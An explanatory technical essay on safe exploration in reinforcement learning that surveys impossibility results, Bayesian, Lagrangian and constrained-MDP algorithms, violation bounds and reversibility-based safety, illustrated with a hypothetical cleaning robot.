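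*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes a harsher version, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. It also has no safe routine to fall back on, so it can only guess.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a version that includes a safe option. In each of $T$ rounds, an agent sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing works well on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar ones it can earn at most 1 but may lose any amount, although the reward cannot change faster than a rate $L$ as inputs become less familiar. Suppose every input lies at distance $T$ from the familiar ones and there are two possible worlds. Committing earns 1 everywhere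 in the good world, and 1 minus $L$ times the distance in the bad world.

Let $L = 1$ and $T = 1{,}000$, and let a fair coin decide whether the agent is in the good world or the bad one. In the bad world, a single commitment earns −999. An agent that ever commits therefore has an expected regret of at least $999/2 = 499.5$, while one that never commits gives up 1 in every round of the good world, for an expected regret of $1{,}000/2 = 500$. In both cases, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the average regret per round does not approach zero.

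Liaw and Plaut also prove that if inputs can be so unfamiliar that their average distance is infinite, there is a reward function under which any learner that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret from that action alone. This applies to standard algorithms for such tasks, because they begin by trying every option once. The result depends on harm having no upper bound. In the two-action task, a first try adds at most 101 points of regret, and conventional theory can treat a loss of that size as acceptable in exchange for information.

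Similar results hold in wider settings. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, a learner that can consult a mentor either does so constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that in environments with traps, an agent guaranteed to become optimal eventually has to try everything, including things that may destroy it.

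All these arguments assume that, before it acts, the learner has no information that distinguishes the good world from the bad one. A label on the switch would provide that information, as would a caretaker the learner can ask or experience with the same make of switch in another building. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible solutions into three groups: all errors are recoverable, the agent has prior knowledge, or it gets outside help. Few real designers start from complete ignorance, so these arguments do not rule out safe learning in practice. But the safety has to come from whatever distinguishes the two worlds, and the existence of a safe optimum cannot do that because both worlds have one.

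The argument does not rule out every safe learner, since an owner who is content with half-speed cleaning can set $p = 0$ and never see a flood. But without further knowledge, the owner cannot have a robot that is sure to be safe in one office and sure to become optimal in the other.

### Counting the learning as part of the policy

One could object that all these examples use the wrong optimum. They compare a learner that starts out ignorant of the environment with a policy that only someone who already knew the environment could have chosen. If the optimum were defined over the whole learning process, including the first tries, a safe optimum would mean safe learning.

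In Bayesian reinforcement learning, the designer begins with a prior, a set of probabilities for the different ways the environment might work. The agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each step, and its current beliefs count as part of the state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the combination of physical state and belief a hyperstate, and the enlarged problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The prior fixes the probability of every observation and Bayes' rule fixes how beliefs change, so nothing in the enlarged problem is unknown. In principle, it can therefore be solved before the agent takes its first step.

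The solution, called the Bayes-optimal policy, specifies what to do after every possible course of events. It explores when the information is worth more than the reward given up to get it, so it needs no added random moves, and $b_n$ and $\pi_n$ in the earlier notation are the same. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a racing car on a track of unknown slipperiness. The Bayes-optimal driver first accelerates and brakes a few times to find out how the car grips, which makes the first lap slower and the later ones faster. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such a policy generally gets less reward than the true optimal policy, because it has to give up some reward to learn.

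The objection is correct as a matter of definition. If the optimal policy already covers the learning, and it is safe, then so is the learning. But it may not be safe. Suppose the robot has a sure action that earns 1 per episode and an untried one. According to its prior, the untried action has a 99 per cent chance of earning 5 in every episode and a 1 per cent chance of causing a single loss of 1,000, after which the robot would return to the sure action. If $n$ episodes remain, trying it now is worth

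$$0.99 \times 5n + 0.01 \times \bigl(-1{,}000 + (n-1)\bigr) = 4.96n - 10.01,$$

while the sure action is worth $n$. With two episodes left, the new action is worth −0.09 against 2, and the robot leaves it alone. With three left, it is worth 4.87 against 3. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore tries the untried action whenever three or more episodes remain. If the prior is accurate, one run in a hundred will end in the loss of 1,000, and the agent will have acted optimally in that run too.

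In terms of the two-office example, this agent has $p = 1$. It does well on average across the possible worlds but is certain to do harm in the bad one. Under the Bayesian approach, there is still a choice between the two kinds of failure, and the prior and the designer's penalty for harm determine that choice.

Both can be varied. If the prior chance of a loss is $q$ and the size of the loss is $K$, the agent tries the new action when

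$$n > \frac{q\,(K+1)}{4\,(1-q)}.$$

If the loss is raised to a million and $q$ stays at 0.01, the agent takes the risk only when the horizon is at least 2,526 episodes. This is an advantage over epsilon-greedy exploration, on which a larger penalty had no effect. But for any finite loss, a long enough horizon makes the risk worth taking, as long as later rewards count in full. If rewards are instead discounted with $\gamma = 0.99$ and there is no fixed end, the agent refuses the 1 per cent risk once the loss exceeds about 39,600.

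The formula uses the agent's estimate of the probability of the loss, not the true probability, so optimal learning is safe only relative to the agent's prior and the penalty it assigns to harm. Suppose the real chance is 30 per cent and the agent believes it is 1 per cent. It will still try the action with three episodes left, and 30 runs in a hundred will end in the loss. An agent that started from a 50 per cent estimate would hold back unless at least 251 episodes remained.

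*Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows the same dependence in experiments where agents on a grid started with different beliefs about the risk of slipping into an unsafe state. One agent's prior put the chance at 1 per cent per step, which was correct, and another's put it at 6.25 per cent. The pessimistic agent regularly walked one cell further before turning, while the agent with the accurate prior probably accepted positions beside unsafe states that the other would have rejected. The agent with the accurate prior therefore ran the greater risk. An accurate prior makes the expected harm easier to predict, but it does not necessarily keep the agent further from danger.

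A bad prior can also mislead an agent permanently. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal under a prior over all computable environments. It shows that for any computable policy, even a bad one, some prior makes AIXI follow that policy unless the policy's expected future reward is already close to zero. This prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. AIXI therefore never departs from the policy, so it never gathers evidence against this belief.

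Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent puts 99 per cent of its belief on an environment that gives no reward after any departure from its current policy. The agent then values departing at 0.01 at most, even if departing would in fact earn close to 1, so it keeps to a policy that earns 0.02. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. It is deliberately contrived, and no engineer would choose it. Their point is that Bayes-optimality alone does not rule out such priors, so a policy that harms and a policy that avoids harm can each be optimal under some prior.

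*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves a more reassuring theorem about Bayesian agents. If there is a policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in a class, the Bayesian policy's average reward does too. No such policy exists in the example of the switch on the wall if the flood ends all cleaning for good, because a robot that never presses the switch falls short in one office and a robot that presses it falls short in the other. If the flood instead causes a one-off loss of 1,000, the theorem can apply, but only because that loss shrinks to nothing when averaged over an endless run, so the guarantee doesn't rule out a disaster on the first evening.

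Few agents could follow a Bayes-optimal policy. Kolter and Ng, in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, describe the exact solution as intractable for all but very restricted cases, because the number of possible beliefs grows too quickly. Their algorithm is a practical substitute that, with high probability, performs almost as well as the Bayes-optimal policy after a limited number of steps. The guarantee doesn't cover those steps, which may include the first try of a dangerous action.

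## Constraints that bind the final policy but not each step of learning

Limiting cost seems like a natural remedy for the weakness of penalties. Ray and colleagues argue for a limit because a fixed penalty does not address safety throughout training, even if its optimal policy avoids every hazard. They take the idea from systems safety, the branch of engineering concerned with accidents, where making a system safe means keeping it out of circumstances that lead to harm. A limit also suits most safety requirements, because reducing cost below some level does not make a robot usefully safer. Designers can set the limit at that level, whereas under a penalty the robot keeps giving up reward to lower cost further.

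Ray and colleagues also conjecture that costs will transfer between tasks better than rewards do, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. Critics object that someone still has to write the cost function and may write it badly, so constraints only move the difficulty elsewhere. The reply is that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. But even a perfect cost function and a well-chosen limit only specify which policies are acceptable, so what happens during training depends on the algorithm that searches for them.

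### How a Lagrangian method learns the limit

Lagrangian methods turn the constrained problem back into one with a single score. With one cost, the score is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ acts as an adjustable penalty. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as the price of violating the constraint. For any fixed $\lambda$, the agent faces an ordinary problem with reward $r - \lambda c$. The method alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price in the light of the policy's cost:

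$$\lambda_{n+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_n + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_n) - d)\bigr).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the price moves, and the maximum keeps it from turning negative, which would reward harm.

Suppose the cleaning robot can reach a mess by a short cut with reward 10 and cost 1, or by a safe route with reward 6 and cost 0. The limit is $d = 0$, so the optimal policy always takes the safe route. Let $\lambda$ start at 0 and $\eta$ be 0.1, with one update each evening, and suppose the robot always finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$. The short cut is worth $10 - \lambda$ and the safe route 6, so the robot takes the short cut while $\lambda$ is below 4. Each evening it does so, $\lambda$ rises by 0.1. After 40 updates the two routes tie, and the robot takes the short cut at most once more, because doing so raises $\lambda$ above 4. The robot therefore violates the limit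 on 40 or 41 evenings before it settles on a policy that satisfies it.

The robot learns the constraint from those violations. If it had happened to take the safe route on the first evening, the excess would have been zero, the penalty on violations would have stayed at zero, and the short cut would still have looked 4 points better.

With a step size of $\eta$, this example produces about $4/\eta$ violations, so a step size of 1 would cut the number to 4 or 5. In larger problems, though, a big step can make the learner too cautious. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that a Lagrangian learner hardly enforces the constraint if its step is too small, and overcorrects if its step is too large. Starting with a Lagrange multiplier of 5 would prevent every violation here, but only a designer who already knew the threshold of 4 could choose that number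 with confidence. When Achiam and colleagues tried a starting multiplier of 1,000 on two simple simulated tasks, the learner respected the limit but sometimes lost a substantial amount of reward.

The protection from a high starting multiplier may also wear off too early. In one of their runs, a simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th iteration, when it learned to run. The reward for unsafe behaviour then grew faster than the multiplier could rise. If the reward for the short cut in the cleaning example jumped from 10 to 30 late in training, the multiplier would have to climb from 4 to 24, which would take another 200 evenings of violations.

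Achiam (2021) reports in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a small change to the update makes it considerably more stable. The standard update only accumulates past excesses over the cost limit. Achiam's version, which borrows from the controllers in thermostats and cruise control, adds a term for the present excess and another for how fast the cost is rising. The last term can restrain an agent whose cost is rising but still below the limit. None of the terms can prevent the cleaning robot's first short cut, because until then there is no cost for them to respond to.

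### Keeping each update within the limit

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, aims to keep every policy in the sequence within the cost limit $d$. It computes a new Lagrange multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the last. It collects episodes under the current policy and uses them to predict how nearby policies would change the reward and the cost. It then picks the policy with the best predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is at most $d$ and whose action probabilities differ from the old ones by at most a small amount $\delta$ on average. The agent can therefore reject a policy whose predicted cost is too high before running it, which the Lagrangian learner in the example could not do.

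The predictions are only approximate, because a new policy visits different states from the old one and the data come from the old one. Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error:

$$J_c(\pi_{n+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change, in any state, that the new policy's choice of action can make to the expected later cost. The bound applies to every exact update, including those early in training, which is a stronger guarantee than the Lagrangian method offers. However, it limits the cost only to $d$ plus a margin that can be very large. With the settings in the paper's experiments, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, the margin is about $5{,}600\,\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above $1/(1-\gamma) = 200$. For a limit of $d = 10$, the bound is therefore weaker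 than this ceiling once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.034.

Achiam and colleagues describe a stricter update that would keep every policy within the limit, provided the first one is. They set it aside because its steps would be too small to be practical when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The version they ran also replaces exact quantities with samples and linear approximations, so it can produce a policy that exceeds the limit. It then has to take a recovery step, which ignores the reward and only lowers the cost. To leave some margin for error, they add an extra cost in states from which a learned model predicts trouble soon. The abstract's phrase "near-constraint satisfaction" describes the method's behavior more accurately than the claim elsewhere in the paper that it guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training.

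In the CPO paper's experiments, simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a strip of safe ground or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian learner overshot and undershot it. Safety Gym, a later set of simulated environments, has harder tasks. Ray and colleagues found that CPO's approximation errors kept it from fully meeting the limit on almost all of them, and that Lagrangian methods did better. Because of these results, Achiam, an author of both papers, turned from CPO to improving the multiplier update.

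### Bounds on the violations of a whole run

A different line of work accepts that a learner will break the limit and asks by how much in total. For a run of $N$ episodes, the total violation is

$$V_+(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl[J_c(\pi_n) - d\bigr]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Efroni and colleagues prove that for OptCMDP, with high probability, both the regret and this total grow no faster than $\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. A million episodes thus allow a violation of order 1,000. The average per episode is then of order 0.001, and it tends to zero as the run gets longer.

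OptCMDP breaks the limit because it is optimistic about harm as well as reward. It evaluates each policy using the lowest cost consistent with the data so far, so an action the agent has hardly tried counts as safe until the data show otherwise. Efroni and colleagues need this optimism for their proof, because with cautious estimates the algorithm might rule out the optimal policy before it had the data to show that it was safe.

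The constant in front of $\sqrt{N}$ matters a great deal in practice. For a problem with $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the leading term is of order $H^2\sqrt{|S|^3|A|N}$. In a toy problem with five of each, this is $625\sqrt{N}$, or 625,000 over a million episodes. The bound on the average violation falls below 0.01 only after almost 4 billion episodes. These figures are upper bounds, and a real run may do far better. But the bound does not restrict when the violations occur. A total of 1,000 could come from the first thousand episodes each exceeding the limit by 1, when an untrained robot is most likely to do harm.

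### Safe episodes that cancel unsafe ones

For Lagrangian algorithms, Efroni and colleagues could bound only a weaker quantity, the signed sum

$$V(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl(J_c(\pi_n) - d\bigr),$$

in which an episode below the limit makes up for an episode above it. Suppose the limit is 1 and the expected cost alternates between 0 and 2. The signed sum is zero after every pair of episodes, although half of all episodes break the limit. Over a million episodes $V$ is 0 and $V_+$ is 500,000. Efroni and colleagues call this error cancellation, and they think it comes from the algorithms themselves and is not just a weakness of their proof.

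The update rule makes it easy to see why. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and never hits its floor again, adding up the updates gives

$$\lambda_{N+1} = \eta \sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(J_c(\pi_n) - d\bigr) = \eta\, V(N).$$

The multiplier is thus a running sum of signed excesses. Keeping the multiplier bounded keeps that sum bounded, but it does not prevent large positive and negative excesses that cancel out.

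The cleaning robot behaves this way if its limit is raised from 0 to 0.5. Each evening on the short cut now adds 0.05 to the penalty for taking it, and each evening on the safe route subtracts 0.05. The robot takes the short cut for 80 evenings, until the penalty reaches 4, and then alternates between the two routes forever. In a million evenings, the signed sum never rises much above 40, while the total violation, which counts only the evenings over the limit, reaches about 250,000. The violations don't show up in the average reward either. The best admissible policy chooses a route by coin toss and earns 8 on average, the same as a robot that earns 10 and 6 on alternate evenings.

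Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, regard this as a serious fault. They point out that nobody can make up for driving a car into a wall by driving too carefully the next time. One could reply that the coin-tossing policy also takes the short cut on half of all evenings, so it causes as many accidents in a year as the alternating one. Ray and colleagues partly agree with this reply. They prefer to count all the cost incurred in training because equal totals usually mean equal risk, though they grant that a run with wild swings is worse than a steady one with the same total. The reply holds for minor damage, such as a chipped skirting board, but not when the cost is zero for 99 episodes and 100 in the next, because the owner may not be able to bear that one episode.

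Müller and colleagues remove the cancellation by damping the swings. They reward the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random, so that it can settle on a mixture instead of jumping from one extreme to the other, and they let the multiplier decay:

$$\lambda_{n+1} = \max\bigl(0,\; (1 - \eta\tau)\,\lambda_n + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_n) - d)\bigr).$$

$\tau$ sets the strength of both changes. The full algorithm also caps $\lambda$ from above. Applied to the cleaning robot with $\tau = 0.01$ and a small enough step, this rule settles on a policy that takes the short cut about 54 per cent of the time. The expected cost is then 0.54 every evening instead of alternating between 0 and 1. This leaves a small permanent excess, which shrinks as $\tau$ gets smaller.

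Müller and colleagues prove that the total violation without cancellation grows no faster than about $N^{0.93}$ over $N$ episodes when $\tau$ and the other settings are tuned to the length of the run. This was the first such result for an algorithm that updates policy and multiplier together in this way. It implies that the share of episodes exceeding the limit by any fixed amount shrinks to zero, and if the algorithm is run with a slightly stricter limit, so does the share exceeding the original limit at all. As a practical guarantee, the bound is very weak. It allows a total violation of order 380,000 over a million episodes, and even with a constant of 1, the bound on the average violation per episode would fall below 0.01 only after some $10^{28}$ episodes.

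Their simulations look much better than that. On small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, the undamped algorithm kept breaking the limit indefinitely, while the damped one's swings died away. Changing the learning rate altered how often the undamped algorithm swung but not how far. They chose the settings by experiment because the theorem's settings would have taken many more episodes to show a benefit. They also built the problems so that reward and safety conflict, since otherwise the swings do not appear.

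Müller and colleagues do not claim safety in every episode. They write that exploring an unknown CMDP without violating its constraints requires further assumptions, because the agent cannot know that an action is unsafe before trying it.

### Zero violation from a known safe policy

The missing assumption can be that the designer already knows a safe policy. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes a known policy $\pi^0$ whose expected cost $c^0$ is strictly below the limit. The basic version also assumes that $c^0$ is known. The paper's algorithm, OptPess-LP, is optimistic about reward, like OptCMDP, but pessimistic about cost. It adds a margin for uncertainty to every cost estimate, whereas OptCMDP subtracts one.

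At first, these estimates put almost every policy's cost above the limit. The agent therefore repeats $\pi^0$ and gathers data until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between $c^0$ and $d$. From then on, it plays whichever policy has the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With a probability that the designer can set arbitrarily close to 1, every policy in the run stays within the limit, and the regret still grows only like $\sqrt{N}$.

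The gap between the safe policy's cost $c^0$ and the limit $d$ determines how much the agent can explore. Suppose the safe policy has a cost of 0.1, the limit is 0.5, and an untried route might have a cost as high as 1. The agent can take the untried route with probability $w$ as long as $0.1(1-w) + w \le 0.5$, so $w$ can be at most 0.44. If the safe policy's cost is 0.45, $w$ can be at most 0.09, and learning takes longer. The regret bound therefore contains the factor $1/(d - c^0)$.

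Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for designers who know the cost of a strictly safe policy but do not have the policy itself. This Lagrangian method starts with a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as data come in. The total violation stays below a constant however long the run lasts, but the total is a signed sum, so late cautious episodes can cancel early violations. The constant is also large, with a leading term of order $H^5|S|^3|A|/(d-c^0)^2$, which is about two million for five each of states, actions and steps and a gap $d-c^0$ of 1.

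| Algorithm | Growth of regret | Growth of violation | Can safe episodes cancel unsafe ones? | Assumed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (Efroni and colleagues) | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ | No | Some policy meets the limit |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP (Efroni and colleagues) | $\sqrt{N}$ | $\sqrt{N}$ | Yes | Some policy is strictly below the limit |
| Damped Lagrangian (Müller and colleagues) | $N^{0.93}$ | $N^{0.93}$ | No | Some policy is strictly below the limit |
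| OptPess-PrimalDual (Liu and colleagues) | $\sqrt{N}$ | Constant | Yes | The cost of a strictly safe policy |
| OptPess-LP (Liu and colleagues) | $\sqrt{N}$ | Zero | No | A strictly safe policy and its cost |

An algorithm with zero violation can still cause harm, because the limit applies to the expected cost of each episode. In the example of the unlabelled switch on the office wall, suppose that the limit is 0.05 floods per evening, a known safe policy leaves the switch alone, and someone repairs any damage before the next evening. In the office with the fan, the regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{N}$ only if the robot presses the switch at some point. The two offices look the same until it does, so in a long enough run the robot is nearly certain to press the switch in the office with the sprinklers too. It can stay within the limit by pressing with a probability of at most 5 per cent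 each evening. If the probability is exactly 5 per cent, the chance of a flood within 100 evenings is over 99 per cent, even though every policy along the way counts as safe.

If a designer who finds this unacceptable sets the limit to zero, the theorem no longer applies. Costs in Liu and colleagues' model are never negative, so no policy can have an expected cost strictly below zero, which leaves the algorithm no slack for exploration.

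Later work relaxes the requirement for a ready-made safe policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) studies tasks in which an agent must reach a goal before it enters a forbidden state, and each episode ends when it does either. The limit $p$ applies to the probability of entering a forbidden state first. The algorithm needs one action known to be safe in each state next to a forbidden one, and it builds the starting policy from those actions. It follows that policy until it finds a better one that is safe under its cautious estimates, and with high confidence it keeps the probability below $p$ in every episode.

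It also needs an upper bound $T$ on the length of an episode. If the agent departs from the safe actions with probability $q$ at each step, its chance of an accident per episode is at most $qT$, so setting $q = p/T$ keeps that chance within $p$. With $p = 0.05$ and episodes of up to 100 steps, the agent may experiment on one dangerous step in 2,000. Without a bound on length, even a tiny risk per step adds up. Mazumdar and colleagues show that an agent with a constant risk at each step, and no goal at which to stop, will eventually enter a forbidden state with probability 1.

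The 2026 method of Wendl and colleagues also starts from a cautious policy and guarantees a limit on expected cost in every episode. Such guarantees apply to each episode separately, but the owner bears the accidents from the whole run. At $p = 0.01$, a learner that uses its full allowance in each of 1,000 episodes will cause ten accidents on average without exceeding the limit in any episode.

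## Harm that cannot be undone

So far, the cleaning robot has started each evening from its dock, whatever happened the evening before. Suppose instead that it works without a break in an empty building with an open stairwell, which it can roll down but not climb. There is nothing to clean in the basement, and nobody comes to carry the robot back up. The basement is a trap, a situation the robot cannot leave and in which its prospects are permanently worse. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other, and so undo any mistake.

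Most proofs that a learner will do well assume an ergodic environment, because this limits how much reward the learner can lose through a mistake. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and the robot can always get back to where it was within 50 steps. It then loses at most about 50 per mistake. Over a thousand mistakes it loses at most about 50,000, which is 5 per cent of the best possible total over a million steps and 0.005 per cent over a billion. If the robot falls down the stairwell at step 100, it loses nearly all of the total, however long the run. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once entered, forces regret to grow in proportion to time.

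A theorist can avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or by resetting the agent to its starting state at intervals. Plaut and colleagues point out that a theorist can also avoid it, less obviously, by measuring regret only from the agent's current state. The robot in the basement then has zero regret, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy adds that algorithms designed for low regret under such assumptions eventually enter every trap they encounter.

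Even with resets, an agent can fail many times before it finds a safe action. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) describes a task in which each episode opens with a choice among $N$ actions. One is valid, and any other ends the episode with no reward. With 100 actions, an agent that tries them in random order without repeats fails in 49.5 episodes on average. The paper proves that for every algorithm, there is some choice of the valid action for which the expected loss is at least 25 episodes' worth of reward. Without resets, the agent would get only one guess, which would have a 99% chance of being wrong.

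A bound on average harm also gives little protection when a single accident cannot be undone. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent per step in a run of 10,000 steps and 0.1 per cent per step in a run of a million. The average risk falls towards zero as runs get longer, which would meet the standard used in most theorems. But the chance of surviving the shorter run is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, less than one in $10^{43}$, and for the longer run it is less than one in $10^{434}$. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total chance of catastrophe over the run, beyond any risk that a competent supervisor would also take, to approach zero.

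### Keeping a way back

If the environment is not ergodic, a designer can still require the agent to behave so that it can probably return. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, built a definition of safety on this idea. The agent starts in a home state $s_0$ and holds a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the ways $P$ in which the environment might work. It explores with a policy $\pi_o$ until a recall time $T$, when it is in some state $S_T$, and then tries to get home with a policy $\pi_r$. The exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy for which

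$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\Bigl[\Pr\bigl(\text{the agent gets from } S_T \text{ to } s_0 \text{ under } \pi_r\bigr)\Bigr] \ge \delta.$$

For a model helicopter learning to fly, $\delta$ is the chance that it can still land safely whenever the experimenter calls it back. Moldovan and Abbeel let the designer choose $\delta$ because requiring $\delta = 1$ is usually too strict, as there is nearly always some very unlikely run of bad luck that would break the helicopter.

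Their definition applies to whole policies because a list of forbidden states would not be enough. In one of their examples, a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same state and action, and the difference is how often the agent goes there. They also require a single return policy that works across the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the way back from the basement is through either the left door or the right one, and the robot can't recover from choosing the wrong door. If it doesn't know which door to use, it can't safely go down, even though a way back exists.

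Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They show that a method for deciding this could also solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with no known polynomial-time solution. They therefore replace the exact condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly.

A locked door shows how the replacement works. Suppose the robot's only way home is through a fire door that is unlocked with probability 0.8, and that a locked door stays locked. The true chance of getting home is 0.8. A tempting short cut is to average the two possible buildings into one, in which the door opens on 80 per cent of tries. In that imaginary building, a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get home, so the short cut hides the danger completely. Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged building but subtract a correction for every uncertain move. For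 a move that either always works or never works, with probability $p$ of the former, the correction is $2p(1-p)$, or 0.32 here. The estimated chance $v$ of getting home then satisfies

$$v = -0.32 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2\,v,$$

which gives $v = 0.6$. They prove that the corrected estimate is never higher than the true chance, so a policy that passes the stricter test is $\delta$-safe. The price is that the agent turns down some moves it could safely make. In one of their grid worlds, where the true chance of return was also 0.8, the agent made the move only if the designer set $\delta$ at 0.6 or less.

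Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover that mapped a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, with terrain heights from satellite data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. Without a safety condition, it soon got stuck in a crater, and over 15,000 steps it reduced the uncertainty of its map by only 3,214 units of entropy. The reduction was 7,680 with $\delta = 0.98$, 12,660 with $\delta = 0.9$ and 35,975 with $\delta = 0.7$. When they set $\delta = 0.98$ but relied on the averaged terrain without the correction, the rover did as badly as with no safety condition.

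In this test, safety also helped learning, because a rover stuck in a crater can't learn anything more. But the results come from one patch of simulated ground, and the rover was given its climbing limits and a rough map before it started. The published algorithm also replans after every step and treats the rover's current position as the new home. This means $\delta$ limits only the risk in each plan, and small risks can add up over a run, just as they do across episodes under a per-episode cost limit.

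Another objection is that reversibility and safety are different properties. A robot that blocks a fire exit for an hour during a fire does harm even if it can return home afterwards. Removing a coffee stain is irreversible, because the robot cannot restore the stain, but it is what the robot is for. The definition also depends on which states the designer counts as home. If home means the dock, a robot that breaks every vase on its rounds still counts as safe as long as it can get back, whereas if home means the office exactly as it was, the definition forbids cleaning.

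Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two ideas in *When to Ask for Help*. They study robots that can get into states, for instance by pushing an object off the table, from which only a person can rescue them, and they note that the robot may not know it has done something irreversible. Moldovan and Abbeel can answer part of the objection because their method accepts further constraints, such as a limit on the probability of leaving a set of states that the designer has marked as safe. That would cover the fire exit if the designer thought of it. To handle the coffee stain, the designer must instead leave it out of the description of home.

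### An agent that must do well in every possible world

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover may leave parts of the map permanently unexplored. A designer who requires the agent to eventually act optimally has less freedom to limit exploration. Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove a severe result about such agents in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

They consider every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate to any desired precision. The environment need not be ergodic, and its rules may change over time. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from then on in environment $\nu$, scaled so that the maximum reward forever is worth 1, and let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect.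 A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \bigl[\,V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\,\bigr] = 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1.$$

Both terms start from the same history, including any disaster in it. Once the robot is at the bottom of the stairs, even the best policy can earn no more reward, so the difference is zero and the robot counts as acting optimally. Cohen and colleagues point this out. An agent can therefore be optimal in the limit despite a disaster on the first day. The disaster helps it meet the standard, because nothing it does afterward can be worse than optimal.

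Theorem 1 needs one assumption about the true environment, which Cohen and colleagues call "No Heaven": the agent never reaches a position where its future value approaches 1. Maximum rewards may occur infinitely often, as long as they do not fill nearly all of the future that the agent cares about. The theorem states that for any event, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either makes it happen or loses the ability to do so.

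Formally, an event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring and a fixed plan of $k$ steps, started in that situation, would bring the event about with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. For the robot, the situation might be standing at the top of the stairs, the plan rolling forward, and the event its own destruction.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose it carries out the plan at the stairs only ten times, although it keeps coming back to the top. Suppose also that a second world is identical to the real one, except that an eleventh attempt would bring maximum reward forever. This second world is computable, so strong asymptotic optimality requires the agent to do well in it. But the two worlds look the same to the agent until it makes an eleventh attempt, so it never makes one in the second world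 either. It therefore misses a reward that was always within reach, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The same argument works for any finite number of attempts.

If each attempt carries a risk of destruction of at least $\varepsilon$, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With an independent risk of 0.1 per cent per attempt, the chance of destruction is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 99.3 per cent after 5,000. A version of the theorem also covers agents that are optimal only on average over time. Cohen and colleagues mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, as an example of a question one might never resolve without testing it.

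The word "incapacitated" in the title refers to the other possibility, that destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to become unable to destroy itself. They grant that this does not hold for a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself and is no less capable for lacking one. If the owner boards up the stairwell before switching the robot on, the theorem still holds but does not imply any harm. The result is much more threatening for an agent that acts in a world its designers have not made safe.

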